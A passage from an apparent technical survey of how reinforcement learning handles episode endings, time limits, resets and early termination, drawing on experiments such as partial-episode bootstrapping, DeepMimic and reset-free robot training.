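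Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Its performance varied between runs from random to expert. The implementation used clips of equal length and ignored episode endings, so in this test every clip looked equally good. The learned reward therefore stayed at its random starting values, and chance determined whether it encouraged long or short episodes.

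Some designers choose the sign of the reward themselves. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) forced a learned reward to be negative for a landing task, where the end of an episode usually means success. It used positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length, which the agent could not change. This approach works only if the designer already knows whether ending the episode is good, which is part of what reward learning is supposed to determine.

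Kostrikov and colleagues instead added an absorbing state to the end of each recording and used the discriminator to learn a reward for being in it. This reward encourages the agent to end the episode if the expert's episodes end in success, and discourages ending if the expert never falls.

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) objected that this treats all endings alike. They used small grid worlds in which an episode could end in success, such as reaching the goal, or failure, such as stepping into lava. They favoured the formula log D − log(1 − D), which they called neutral because it gives positive rewards for expert-like actions and negative rewards for others. With this formula, an agent that repeats part of the route loses about as much on each step back as it gains on each step forward.

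In one of the tasks, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only opening the red one counted as success. Agents trained with the always-positive reward succeeded in none of the trials, compared with 26% for the learned reward for endings, 93% for the always-negative reward and 97% for the neutral reward. Across all five tasks, agents trained with the neutral reward succeeded in at least 91% of trials. The comparison is not quite fair to the learned reward, because Jena and colleagues tested their own version of it with a different learning algorithm. Each method also had only three training runs.

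Their argument that the neutral reward removes both biases also assumes a perfect discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the same formula gives mostly negative rewards early in training, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. As with the wolf, the objective may suit only an agent that is already skilled.

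*Arrive and Survive* (2026) addresses a related gap in the standard objective for agents that learn to reach goals by comparing the futures that follow their actions. When a failure ends an episode, part of the future is missing. The standard objective ignores how much is missing, so it overestimates the value of risky actions. The paper corrects the objective for the missing share, using only a signal for whether the agent has failed. With this correction, agents both survived and reached their goals more often.

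These experiments are the best support for the view. In the three-state test, the best behaviour is indisputable, and whether the agent finds it depends largely on the bias in the reward.

### Ending the episode at each intervention

In the experiment from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a policy's success rate collapsed because each stop by its supervisor counted as a termination. The experiment took place entirely in simulation. The robot was a lunar lander from a standard test problem, and another trained policy acted as the human supervisor.

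The lander started with a policy learned from demonstrations. The fine-tuning method normally balances closeness to this prior policy against a penalty for each stop. With that penalty set to zero, the lander should have kept behaving as before. According to the researchers, the reward it lost when an episode ended early outweighed the incentive to stay close to the prior policy.

Supporters of this view can count the case as a badly written objective, because the rule for ending episodes contained a penalty that nobody had noticed. Those who blame the handling of episode endings can also cite it, because the fix was to treat each stop as a truncation and did not change the reward. The two sides disagree mostly about whether an ending rule is part of the objective.

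### Putting a price on resets

If an objective assigns the wrong value to resets, a designer can make the task a continuing one and penalize each reset. Wan and colleagues tested this with four standard algorithms on five simulated robots. They trained each algorithm on both the episodic version of a task and a continuing version with a 10-point penalty per reset, then ran all the trained policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version.

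The contrast was greatest on Humanoid, a simulated person. With the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, the policy from the continuing task needed 163.5 resets on average, compared with 1.4 for the policy from the episodic task. The policy that fell more often also scored higher, at 8.01 points per step compared with 6.16. It lost about 1,635 points to resets in total, or 0.16 per step, which is much less than its lead of 1.85 points per step.

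The episodic agent was cautious because it lost much more reward by falling than the other agent did. At 6.16 points per step and γ = 0.99, a fall that ends the episode forfeits about 600 points of discounted future reward. Each agent did well under the objective it had trained on, so neither misbehaved. Most other combinations of robot and algorithm showed the same pattern. One exception was the PPO algorithm on Walker2D, where the episodic policy had fewer resets (10 compared with 74) and also earned more per step (5.14 compared with 4.52).

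Wan and colleagues then trained agents with a penalty of 1 or 100 points per reset. The table shows the results for SAC, again over 10,000 steps. The rewards exclude these penalties.

| Robot | Reward per step, price 1 | Reward per step, price 100 | Resets, price 1 | Resets, price 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14.99 | 14.53 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ant | 7.61 | 6.67 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Hopper | 4.07 | 4.26 | 50.2 | 35.4 |
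| Humanoid | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| Walker2D | 5.84 | 5.75 | 76.4 | 197.8 |

On Humanoid, raising the reset penalty nearly eliminated resets with almost no loss of reward. This shows that the penalty worked very well, but it also weakens the claim that falling was the best answer to the original reward. At a penalty of 1 per reset, 215 resets lowered the reward by only 0.02 points per step. After penalties, the policy that kept falling earned 7.62 per step, and the careful one would have earned 7.61. The written objective therefore hardly distinguished between the two ways of walking until the penalty was raised.

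### Whether a price creates new distortions

A penalty is one more thing the designer can get wrong. A high penalty may make an agent too timid, and there is some evidence for this. On Ant, a four-legged robot, three of the four algorithms earned less reward at a penalty of 100. With DDPG, the reward fell from 7.13 to 4.60 per step while resets rose from 21.0 to 29.3. On Humanoid, PPO's reward fell from 7.66 to 6.28, and it still needed 112 resets. Resets also increased for SAC on Walker2D, but this may be due to chance because the runs varied enormously.

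In other cases, a higher reset penalty both increased reward and reduced resets. With TD3, another standard algorithm, the Humanoid's reward rose from 6.21 to 7.78 per step and its resets fell from 274.6 to 5.5. Wan and colleagues conclude that designers have to tune the penalty to the algorithm, and that nobody yet knows how to choose it. This is a problem for the view that the objective alone is at fault, because if the penalty expresses how much the designer minds a reset, it should not depend on the learning algorithm.

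The same study shows more clearly that the objective is not the only source of failure. The researchers added 100 to every reward in their continuing tasks. This did not change the ranking of policies, but it badly hurt performance in almost every combination of task and algorithm, and SAC on Humanoid ended up worse than random actions. The constant makes every value estimate very large, and errors in those estimates can hide the small differences between good and bad states. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward removed the damage.

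A penalty can also teach an agent to avoid the task itself, because many useless behaviours avoid the penalty. In another of the lunar lander experiments, the supervisor intervened only when the lander descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only on the penalty for these interventions avoided them by staying away from the ground. When the researchers combined the penalty with the prior policy, which contained some information about landing, the agent learned to land.

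The added information mattered even more when the penalty was less precise. When the supervisor reacted without delay and could step in anywhere, the penalty alone produced successful landings 62% of the time, compared with 99% for the combined method. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the penalty alone succeeded only 1% of the time, while the combined method still reached 99%.

Designers can also limit the total penalty in an episode. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands with human help, penalises the last few steps before a person takes over, with the largest penalty on the final one. It scales the penalty to the reward for success and applies it only to the first few interventions in each episode, so even a robot that needs a lot of help cannot build up penalties that outweigh that reward.

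No choice of penalty eliminates reset dependence. The careful Humanoid still fell about twice in 10,000 steps, and the simulator reset it to standing each time.

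## The view that mishandled time limits are at fault

An agent with a well-designed reward can still learn the wrong behaviour if its learning algorithm does not account correctly for why episodes end. Pardo and colleagues argued in 2018 that much of what looks like a bad objective comes from treating a time limit as a termination or not telling the agent how much time is left, and that a programmer can fix either mistake in a few lines of code.

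The right fix depends on whether the task really ends at time T. A basketball player needs to know how much time is left in the game. A warehouse robot's work continues past the 1,000 steps at which its simulator stops, so the robot should learn as if there were no time limit.

### Tasks that really end at time T

If the task ends at time T, an agent at step t can collect only T − t more rewards. The value of its position and the best action therefore depend on how much time is left. An agent that observes only its position cannot distinguish being there early from being there late, a problem known as state aliasing.

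To such an agent, the end of the episode looks like a random event that could happen at any step. The apparent risk also depends on what the agent does. If it stands in one spot for the whole episode, it sees the episode end there once every T steps, but if it always leaves that spot immediately, it never sees an episode end there. The environment therefore seems to change as the agent's behaviour changes during training.

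Pardo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny task called Last Moment. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap with no exit, and every further step there costs 1 point. Jumping on the last step earns 1 in total, jumping one step earlier earns 0, and jumping on the first step earns 2 − T. An agent that knows the time remaining can learn to stay for T − 1 steps and then jump. An agent that sees only "A" has to behave the same way on the first step as on the last, so the best it can do is stay put and earn nothing. (There is a small exception at T = 2, where tossing a coin at each step earns 0.25 on average. From T = 3 onwards, staying is best.)

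In Last Moment, the agent lacks information it needs. Their second example shows that hiding the remaining time can also corrupt the value estimates. An agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 50 points in the top-right corner and one worth 20 in the bottom-left. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying still. The agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends after three steps or at a goal. The best policy is to walk to a goal if one is within reach and otherwise stay still.

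The agent learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each cell through bootstrapping. A cell next to the large goal correctly gets a value of 49. Further away, any given step has about a one-in-three chance of being the last. The algorithm bootstraps from the next cell in the other two-thirds of cases, so the value of a cell s settles at

v(s) = ⅔ × (−1 + γ × best v(s′)) + ⅓ × (−1),

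where s′ ranges over the neighbouring cells. With γ = 0.99, this simplifies to −1 plus 0.66 times the value of the best neighbour. A cell two steps from the large goal gets a value of 31.3, a cell three steps away gets 19.7, and a cell four steps away gets 12.0.

That last figure is wrong because the agent can't walk four steps in the three time steps it has left. The cell is worth zero unless the small goal is within reach. But the algorithm values walking at 12.0 and staying at 7.9, so the agent sets off, runs out of time and loses 3 points. Pardo and colleagues found that the agent always headed for the closest goal, whether or not it could get there in time. When they gave it a separate table of values for each time step, it easily learned the best policy.

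Methods that update only once the return is complete do not have this leak, because they never copy a value from one cell to the next. They still fail at Last Moment, where the agent cannot tell which step is the last.

Knowing the time also lets an agent adjust how much risk it takes. In another of the paper's tasks, a car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. With unlimited time, a car that always waits is certain to arrive, whereas one that always overtakes crashes about 65% of the time. But when the deadline is close and the exit is far, overtaking gives the car a better chance of arriving in time. An agent that knew the time learned to switch between the two. Agents without this information settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and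 overtaking, which differed between training runs.

The effect also appears on standard benchmarks. Pardo and colleagues trained the PPO algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the time remaining as an extra input. At γ = 0.99, the two versions often improved together at first, and then the version without the time input levelled off, for example on Walker2D and Humanoid. Early in training, the robot falls long before the time limit, so the limit hardly affects it. As the robot improves, more of its episodes reach the limit and more of its targets conflict, so the error grows. At γ = 1, later rewards are not discounted, so a false ending removes all the remaining reward at full weight, and the version without the time input often collapsed.

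The best-known result involves Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of 300 steps. When it could observe the time remaining, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then dive just before the end. The dive gains distance, and the robot isn't penalized for falling because the episode ends before it hits the ground.

Whether the dive is an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. In a 300-step race, it is the winning move. If the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping and chose 300 steps only for convenience, the dive is useless outside training, and giving the robot the time made the dive possible.

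### Tasks cut at time T only for training

When the limit exists only for training, the agent should maximise the endless return, even though it never sees more than the first part of it. Bootstrapping makes this possible. The endless return from step t splits at the cut:

return from t = rewards up to T + γᵀ⁻ᵗ × return from T.

The algorithm cannot observe the return from T, because the simulator has already reset the robot. But the expected value of that return is exactly what v estimates for the state reached at the cut, here called s_T. Replacing the missing part with the estimate gives

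v(s) = average of [rewards up to T + γᵀ⁻ᵗ × v(s_T)].

When only one step remains, this becomes r + γv(s′), the target for a truncation given earlier. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

Dropping the second term matters more as the time limit gets closer. For the endless walker, whose state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, rewards after the limit account for only 5 of those points with 300 steps to go, about 60 with 50 steps to go, and 99 on the last step. Dropping the term therefore does the most harm in short training episodes, where the robot is always near the limit.

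Partial-episode bootstrapping must bootstrap from s_T, the state the robot reached before the reset. The agent then never learns that it jumped back to the start, so it has no incentive to seek or avoid such a jump. In a continuing task, by contrast, the algorithm bootstraps from the starting state that follows the reset.

In the grid with two goals, this one change made the agent always go for the goal worth 50. That is the best policy without a time limit, since even from a cell next to the small goal, walking to the large one is worth more if it takes no more than 23 steps. The original agent, which headed for the closest goal, was wrong with or without the time limit. It wasted moves on goals it could not reach in three steps, and it settled for 20 points when an agent with unlimited time would have gone for 50. This is the best reason to treat mishandled time limits as a separate fault,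 because the wolf that hit the rock may have been doing what earned it the most reward, whereas this agent's behaviour was not optimal under any objective its designers might have had in mind.

The most striking result was on Hopper. Trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on short episodes, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time, before the researchers stopped the test. The training episodes lasted 200 steps according to the paper's introduction and 300 according to its experimental section, so the robot kept hopping for thousands of times longer than any episode it had trained on. On both Hopper and Walker2D, the corrected algorithm did much better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on episodes of 1,000 steps.

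This shows that short episodes with frequent resets don't necessarily produce a policy that works only for short periods. It doesn't show that the robot could cope without resets in general, because a fall still ended every episode.

The researchers also built a task with no natural end. A ball earns 1 point for pushing a cube to a target, and then a new target appears elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The corrected agent reached far more targets per test than the standard one. An algorithm that treats step 50 as the end of the task assigns no value to being well placed for the next target, though the score in a longer run depends mostly on that.

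Mishandled time limits also interfere with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Earlier researchers had found that a large buffer could badly slow learning in a simple maze where the agent lost 1 point per step and episodes stopped after 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result and then added bootstrapping at the time limit. Learning became much faster, and the size of the buffer made almost no difference.

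Their explanation is that old time-outs reflect how the agent used to behave. The reward in this maze probably worsened the problem. When a time-out counts as terminal, the interrupted step gets a target of −1, as if the agent had reached the goal. An untrained agent wanders and times out all over the maze, and a large buffer keeps these misleading targets long after the agent has stopped wandering.

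The same reasoning applies to resets at random moments. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), the agent returned to the start with a fixed probability before each action, and no learning update used that jump. The resets therefore changed which states the agent practised in but not the best policy, at least when the algorithm stores its values in a table.

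### What changed in the software

In 2020, other researchers found the same effect with a different algorithm, TD3. *Learning to Locomote* tested bootstrapping at the time limit, which it called the "infinite bootstrap", on simulated walking robots, with ten runs per setting. The technique brought significant improvements, above all on Ant and HalfCheetah. This fits the explanation well, because these robots reach the time limit more often. HalfCheetah has no rule that ends an episode after a fall, so all its episodes last until the limit. The paper also noted that researchers often overlooked the technique or left it undocumented.

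The software was part of the problem. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, gave a single "done" signal at the end of an episode. A separate field recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but the documentation did not explain why that mattered. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only the one for the TensorFlow Agents library handled time limits correctly.

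Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium has kept them. The foundation's tutorial on time limits gives the corrected target as

r + γ × (1 − terminated) × v(s′),

where "terminated" is 1 at a true end and 0 otherwise. The incorrect version has "done" in its place. For tasks with a real deadline, the library also includes a tool that adds the time to the agent's observations.

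The developers had considered gentler changes, such as a "done" signal that carried extra information or returning the discount factor at each step, as TensorFlow Agents does. They rejected both partly because old programs would have kept running and making the mistake. The new signals make old programs fail, so their owners have to look at the code. That doesn't guarantee a correct repair, since a programmer can merge the two signals back into one.

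By 2026 the distinction was part of the textbook account. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the most consequential implementation detail in the field, which is probably too strong as a general claim. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to compare over 50 such details, and were most surprised by the effect of how the policy network is initialised. Shrinking the starting weights in its last layer improved performance on Humanoid by 66%.

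Pardo and colleagues themselves give several reasons why agents that cannot observe the time remaining often do fairly well. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, as with the five-minute limit in Atari games. The observations may contain hints about the time, such as how far the robot has travelled. Or the discount factor may be low enough that rewards after the time limit would add little value.

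Mistakes also persist where the new signals don't reach. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) investigated why the SAC algorithm had done much worse than PPO in simulators that run thousands of robots at once. They identified three causes, including the handling of time limits. When an episode ends, the simulator resets the robot immediately and by default gives the algorithm only the new starting state. If the algorithm bootstraps from this state, it assigns a robot that was toppling over at the time limit the value of one standing upright.

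PPO can avoid this problem by estimating the value at the time limit immediately, since it soon discards the data. SAC reuses each step many times while its policy and value estimates keep changing, so a stored estimate goes out of date. Sabatini and colleagues therefore changed the simulator to provide the state before the reset, stored that state, and recomputed its value at every update. They also fixed the other two causes, badly scaled exploration and slow spread of reward information. SAC then matched PPO on all seven legged robots they tested. They did not report the effect of each fix separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the time-limit fix.

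Some fast libraries still don't distinguish between episodes that end naturally and episodes cut off by a time limit. In *rl-triton*, Zehnder (2026) compares software that computes learning targets on graphics processors with the equivalent code in PufferLib, a library built for speed. PufferLib's code had a single "done" flag for each step and no way to supply a value for the state where an episode was cut off. This value has to be supplied separately because the next entry in memory already belongs to a new episode.

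Zehnder distinguishes both kinds of ending from a third boundary, where the program stops collecting data mid-episode to update the network. The episode has not ended, so the algorithm has to bootstrap there too. Zehnder also points out that mistakes at these boundaries tend to produce plausible numbers instead of crashes. A test that looks only for invalid numbers will miss these mistakes, which may be why they have lasted so long.

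Agents built on language models have similar boundaries, for example when an episode is too long for the model's context window and the software splits it into several training samples. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) applies the same rule to these splits, so that only a true termination stops bootstrapping.

### Where correct targets are not enough

Bootstrapping at the time limit replaces the missing rewards with an estimate, so the estimate has to be accurate. Suppose an agent always starts at one end of a corridor of 100 cells, and its episodes stop after 50 steps. It can reach cell 50 only on the last step. No step ever starts from that cell, so no experience corrects its value. If the algorithm happens to overestimate that value, the error spreads to the values of earlier cells. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend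 varying the starting states so that the agent also experiences places it could not otherwise reach in time.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* avoids relying on the estimate by running the simulation past the time limit. This is possible only if the episode can continue, so it can't be done with old recordings.

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) presents a method for estimating how well a robot arm's policy works from such recordings, where episodes ended in success or timed out. Without bootstrapping, every state in a timed-out episode counts as a failure, even if the arm was about to recover. With bootstrapping, a state gets a better value if it resembles one from a successful episode. The method consistently did best on the measure for successes but worst on the one for failures, because some hopeless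 states closely resemble promising ones.

Correct targets also cannot replace the experience an agent misses when an episode is cut short. In the lunar lander experiments from *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, the researchers treated each stop by the supervisor as a truncation, and then made the supervisor unreliable. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments when it should have stepped in, the lander still succeeded 95% of the time. When the supervisor made a needless stop in 99% of episodes, success fell to 61%. A missed stop only weakens the penalty, but a needless one also keeps the agent from experiencing the rest of the episode, which for a lander often includes the landing.

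More generally, agents can fail in states that never appear in training. In *Learning to Locomote*, a Walker2D agent that always started from nearly the same pose scored 2,459 from that pose. When the researchers drew each joint's starting angle from 30% of its range, the same agent scored 644, while an agent trained with that variety scored 2,359. With the full range, the scores were 10 and 585. HalfCheetah was an exception, where the agent trained from the narrow start did slightly better. This experiment did not compare ways of handling time limits, but a better target at step 1,000 seems unlikely to teach a robot to recover from a pose it has never been in.

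The view explains even less when dying or crashing really does increase the agent's return. With correct targets, the Road Runner agent would just have a more accurate estimate of the value of dying. The wolf's collision with the rock was a true termination, worth −1 under any correct treatment. Among the recorded cases, the falling towers that Karl Sims evolved come closest to a problem with time limits, but evolution keeps no value estimates to bootstrap from.

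Neither "termination" nor "time limit" describes a collision well. Treating a crash as a termination ignores what follows it. But if the algorithm treats it like a time limit and bootstraps from the state after the reset, the crash barely lowers the value estimate, as though the car had returned to the road instantly. *ReBound* uses a semi-Markov method, in which a single transition can last many steps. If recovery takes 100 steps with no reward, for example, the value of driving on is discounted to 37% at γ = 0.99. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) credits Pardo and colleagues with separating the ends of value estimates from resets, but adds that nobody has systematically studied how collisions should end episodes in robot navigation. It also cites work in which resetting many parallel simulations at the same moment made learning less stable, a timing problem that correct labels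 would not solve.

There is some evidence that false terminal updates can stabilise learning in very long episodes, so the theoretically correct target does not always produce the best training results.

Finally, a person has to decide whether a time limit is part of the task, because the algorithm cannot. Pardo and colleagues trained the same Hopper robot under both assumptions. When the limit was part of the task, the best robot dived at step 300. When it was not, the best robot was still hopping after a million steps. Benchmarks often mix the two settings by training agents as if the task were endless, then scoring them on the total reward from a fixed number of steps. Under that score, a robot that dives at the end can beat one that is ready to keep hopping.

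## The view that resets and early termination should be kept

Most researchers who train agents in simulation don't see resets as a fault. A simulator can easily put a robot into any state, so researchers use resets wherever they help an agent learn something it would otherwise miss. Many trained policies will also do jobs that start afresh each time, so training in episodes resembles the job.

### Starting in mid-air and stopping at a fall

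In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate short recordings of human movement, including walks, cartwheels and backflips. At every step, the reward measured how closely the character's pose and movement matched the recording. The researchers credited much of their success to two episode design choices that most earlier work had treated as fixed parts of the problem.

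One choice was where an episode begins. A character that always starts from standing must make a carefully coordinated jump before it can discover that rotating in the air earns reward, and until then it has no reason to learn the jump. Jumping even lowers its return at first, because it can't yet land. Peng and colleagues instead started each episode at a random moment in the recording, with the character in the pose from that moment. The character therefore began some episodes upside down in mid-air and others just before the landing. It could learn to land early in training, and bootstrapping could then carry the value of a good landing back to the jump.

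The other choice was early termination. An episode ended as soon as the torso or head touched the ground, and the character got no reward for the time that remained. Without this rule, a character on the floor could still earn some reward by moving its limbs in time with the recording, so a fall would lose it only part of the remaining reward instead of all of it.

Early termination also changes the training data. Suppose an untrained character learning a backflip falls after one second of a 20-second episode. If the episode continues, 95% of the data shows the character struggling on the floor, and the network uses most of its capacity on states that hardly matter for the backflip. Peng and colleagues compare this to class imbalance, where nearly all of a classifier's training examples belong to one class. If the episode ends at the fall, the same number of steps yields twenty attempts instead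 of one.

They tested both choices by removing one at a time. The scores below are average returns, scaled so that 1 is the highest possible.

| Skill | Both | Early termination only | Random starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Removing early termination more than halved the scores for the three acrobatic skills but barely changed the score for walking. The low scores presumably come from characters miming on the floor, a behaviour the researchers describe.

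Random starts had a much smaller effect on the scores, but the scores understate their importance. Without them, the character never learned a full backflip. It made a small hop backwards, stayed upright, and still scored 0.73. The imitation reward barely distinguished the hop from the flip, so the random starts were making up for a weakness in the written objective.

Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the researchers say other runs behaved consistently. During the tests, they switched off early termination and started every episode from the same state. The characters had therefore learned skills they could perform without early termination or varied starting states, at least as long as they didn't fall.

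Both techniques are still common. *SimGenHOI* (2025) calls early termination standard and extends it to robots that handle objects. It also ends an episode when the object strays more than half a metre from its intended path, or when the robot loses contact with it for more than ten frames. *BeyondMimic* (2025) starts more episodes in the parts of a movement where the robot often fails, but still samples some starting points uniformly so that the robot doesn't forget the easy parts.

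Random starts have drawbacks too. According to *Track-and-Complete* (2026), they can hide errors that build up when a robot performs a movement from the beginning, so the method also trains on episodes that start at the beginning. *ConTrack* (2026), on robot hands, warns that copying a pose from a recording can put a hand and an object into a contact that the simulator can't reproduce, and the agent may be unable to recover from such a start. It instead starts episodes from a library of complete simulator states.

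### Using resets to add experience

Early termination removes states from the training data, but resets can add states that the agent would otherwise rarely reach. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) based OmniReset, a method for training robot arms, on this use of resets. The method needs no recordings of the task to start from.

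The software first finds about 1,000 ways to grip the object, and a range of positions just short of the goal, such as a peg partly inserted in its hole. It then generates four groups of starting states:

- the object on the table, with the gripper somewhere else in the workspace
- the gripper close to the object, open or closed
- the object held in the air
- the object near its goal, with the gripper touching it

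Each episode starts from a state drawn at random from these groups, and the robot isn't told in what order to pass through them. It first learned to succeed from states near the goal, then gradually from states further away, without anyone designing that progression. For inserting a drawer, it didn't use the states in which it held the drawer, and instead learned to flip the drawer over and push it in.

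Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that each learned from 100 successful demonstrations, including one that started episodes at points along a demonstration, as DeepMimic does. When the object always started within a patch of about 2 by 2 centimetres, the other methods made some progress. When it could start anywhere in an area of about 40 by 30 centimetres, they consistently struggled, while OmniReset succeeded in about 90% to 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg and inserting a drawer. Its policies also kept working after pushes that quickly made the others fail.

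The varied starts had to be combined with many simulators running in parallel. With fewer simulators, the robot learned to finish the task from near the goal but not to do all of it. It also learned more slowly and succeeded less often when the range of grips was narrower. The method depends on software that can find good grips, and the researchers have not shown that it works for two arms or for hands with many fingers.

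Less is known in theory about how much resets can help. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that can return a simulator to states they have already visited. Earlier work had proved that this helps when value estimates have a simple linear form, but researchers knew almost nothing about the general case, which includes neural networks.

### Five tasks without resets

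DeepMimic's comparison varied how episodes begin and end but kept the resets. Wan and colleagues removed them from five simulated tasks. In Swimmer and SpecialAnt, a robot has to move forward as fast as possible. In HumanoidStandup, a humanoid robot has to get up from the floor. In Reacher, an arm has to reach a target, and in Pusher, it has to push an object to one. In the arm tasks, the target or object position changed every 50 or 100 steps, but the arm was not reset.

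The researchers chose tasks in which an agent can always get back to any state that matters, so irreversible states can't explain any failures. They gave the four-legged Ant a wider range of leg movement so that it could right itself after flipping over, and named this version SpecialAnt.

They trained four algorithms on each task, with ten runs of 3 million steps per combination. All four did reasonably well on Pusher, and two did on Reacher. On the other three tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in more than half of its runs.

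To test whether the missing resets were to blame, the researchers made versions of each task that reset at random with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. At the lowest rate, an agent gets only about 300 resets in 3 million steps. The resets did not depend on the agent's behaviour, so it could not cause or avoid them, and they did not penalise bad states as early termination does.

For each algorithm, Wan and colleagues took the best result from the three versions and compared it with the result without resets. They measured both from the reward per step of an agent that acts at random:

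gain = (reward with resets − random reward) / (reward without resets − random reward) − 1.

A gain of 100% means that the agent's advantage over random behaviour doubled. The table shows the gains in per cent.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| HumanoidStandup | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| SpecialAnt | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Reacher | none given | 0.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
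| Pusher | 2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

On Swimmer, SAC's advantage over random behaviour was almost 15 times as large with resets. That figure is so high partly because SAC had learned little without them. DDPG has no figure for Reacher because it did worse than random without resets. Choosing the best of three versions also favours resets slightly. The researchers appear to have measured the reward while the resets were still happening, so the table shows that rare resets help during training but not that the resulting policies would work without them.

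### Two reasons why rare resets help

Wan and colleagues plotted the states that the agents visited and found two different causes. In HumanoidStandup, a DDPG agent spent long periods with its torso low and in nearly the same position. The agent could physically have left this position, but its small random variations in behaviour never got it out. A reset moved it elsewhere without requiring any skill.

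Without resets, a TD3 agent on Swimmer explored too widely. The robot is a chain of segments, and the agent observes the angle of the front one. This angle is unbounded, so it grows in magnitude as long as the robot keeps turning in the same direction. Without resets, it drifted from 0 to −50 radians in the first million steps, which is about eight full turns. A full turn leaves the robot in the same physical situation, but the network receives a value it has not been trained on and has to learn what to do again. Resets kept returning the angle to about zero.

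The researchers tested this explanation by converting every angle to the equivalent value between −π and π, which changed nothing about the robot or its movements. Agents trained this way, still without resets, improved on the original Swimmer results by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. DDPG gained far more than it had from resets, while TD3 and SAC gained about three-quarters as much.

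The wrapped-angle test therefore makes the Swimmer results weaker evidence for resets. Most of the benefit of resets came from compensating for a poor choice of observations, which a programmer could correct in one line of code. Subtracting the average reward, the fix that worked for inflated rewards, also helped SAC greatly on Swimmer, although the researchers measured that gain over the whole of a shorter run.

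Neither change is a general substitute for resets. Subtracting the average reward didn't help SAC on HumanoidStandup, where the problem was that the agent got stuck, and Wan and colleagues did not find a comparable fix for that. An agent that explored better might not need resets there, but the four standard algorithms did.

The designer's choice of when to reset can help too. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues removed the automatic reset after a fall and let the agent request one at any step. PPO did better this way on two robots, but on Humanoid all four algorithms did considerably worse, and DDPG scored below a random policy with automatic resets. In principle, an agent that can request resets should do at least as well, because it can learn to request one whenever it falls. But an automatic reset spares the agent from having to learn which falls it can't recover from.

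### Whether every collision needs a reset

Someone can favour resets in general and still think designers use them too often. Training for robot navigation usually ends an episode at the first collision. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* argues that this takes the robot away from difficult spots just when it needs to practise there.

The researchers gave the robot a collision budget, K. It lost 10 points for each collision, but the episode continued from the same place, with the same obstacles and goal, until the robot had collided K times. The episode still reset when the robot reached the goal or ran out of time.

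The learning algorithm still treated every collision as a termination, so later rewards could not make a collision look less bad. The researchers also left out of the training data the first step that took the robot clear of an obstacle. Any collision counted as failure in their tests, as in ordinary training, so they didn't want the robot to value states that come after one. The extra time gave the robot more practice near obstacles, but the method was not designed to teach it to recover from a collision.

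The researchers trained each version ten times for 50,000 steps in a simulator. With a budget of two collisions, the robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with a reset at every collision. Its final success rate was also higher, at 96% compared with 93% in the training environment and 80% compared with 74% in a new one. In trials with three real robots, the policy trained with a budget of two reached its goals where the standard one got stuck or hit something, but the researchers give no success rates for these trials.

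A budget of 50 did worse than the standard method throughout training. The robot probably collected too many near-identical collisions while stuck against the same obstacle, which resembles the imbalance that DeepMimic's early termination prevents. When the researchers kept a collision in the training data only if the robot's heading had changed by at least 3 degrees since the last one, the budget mattered much less. The experiment supports resetting less often after collisions, but not eliminating those resets.

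### When to reset thousands of simulators

The timing of resets also matters when many simulators run at once. PPO typically collects a few steps from every simulator, updates the policy, then discards the data. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and PPO updates after every 25. If all the simulators start together, the first update uses only steps 1 to 25, the second only steps 26 to 50, and so on until they all reset. A robot learning to stack cubes would see thousands of attempts to reach a cube, then thousands of attempts to place one, and could forget how to reach while learning to place.

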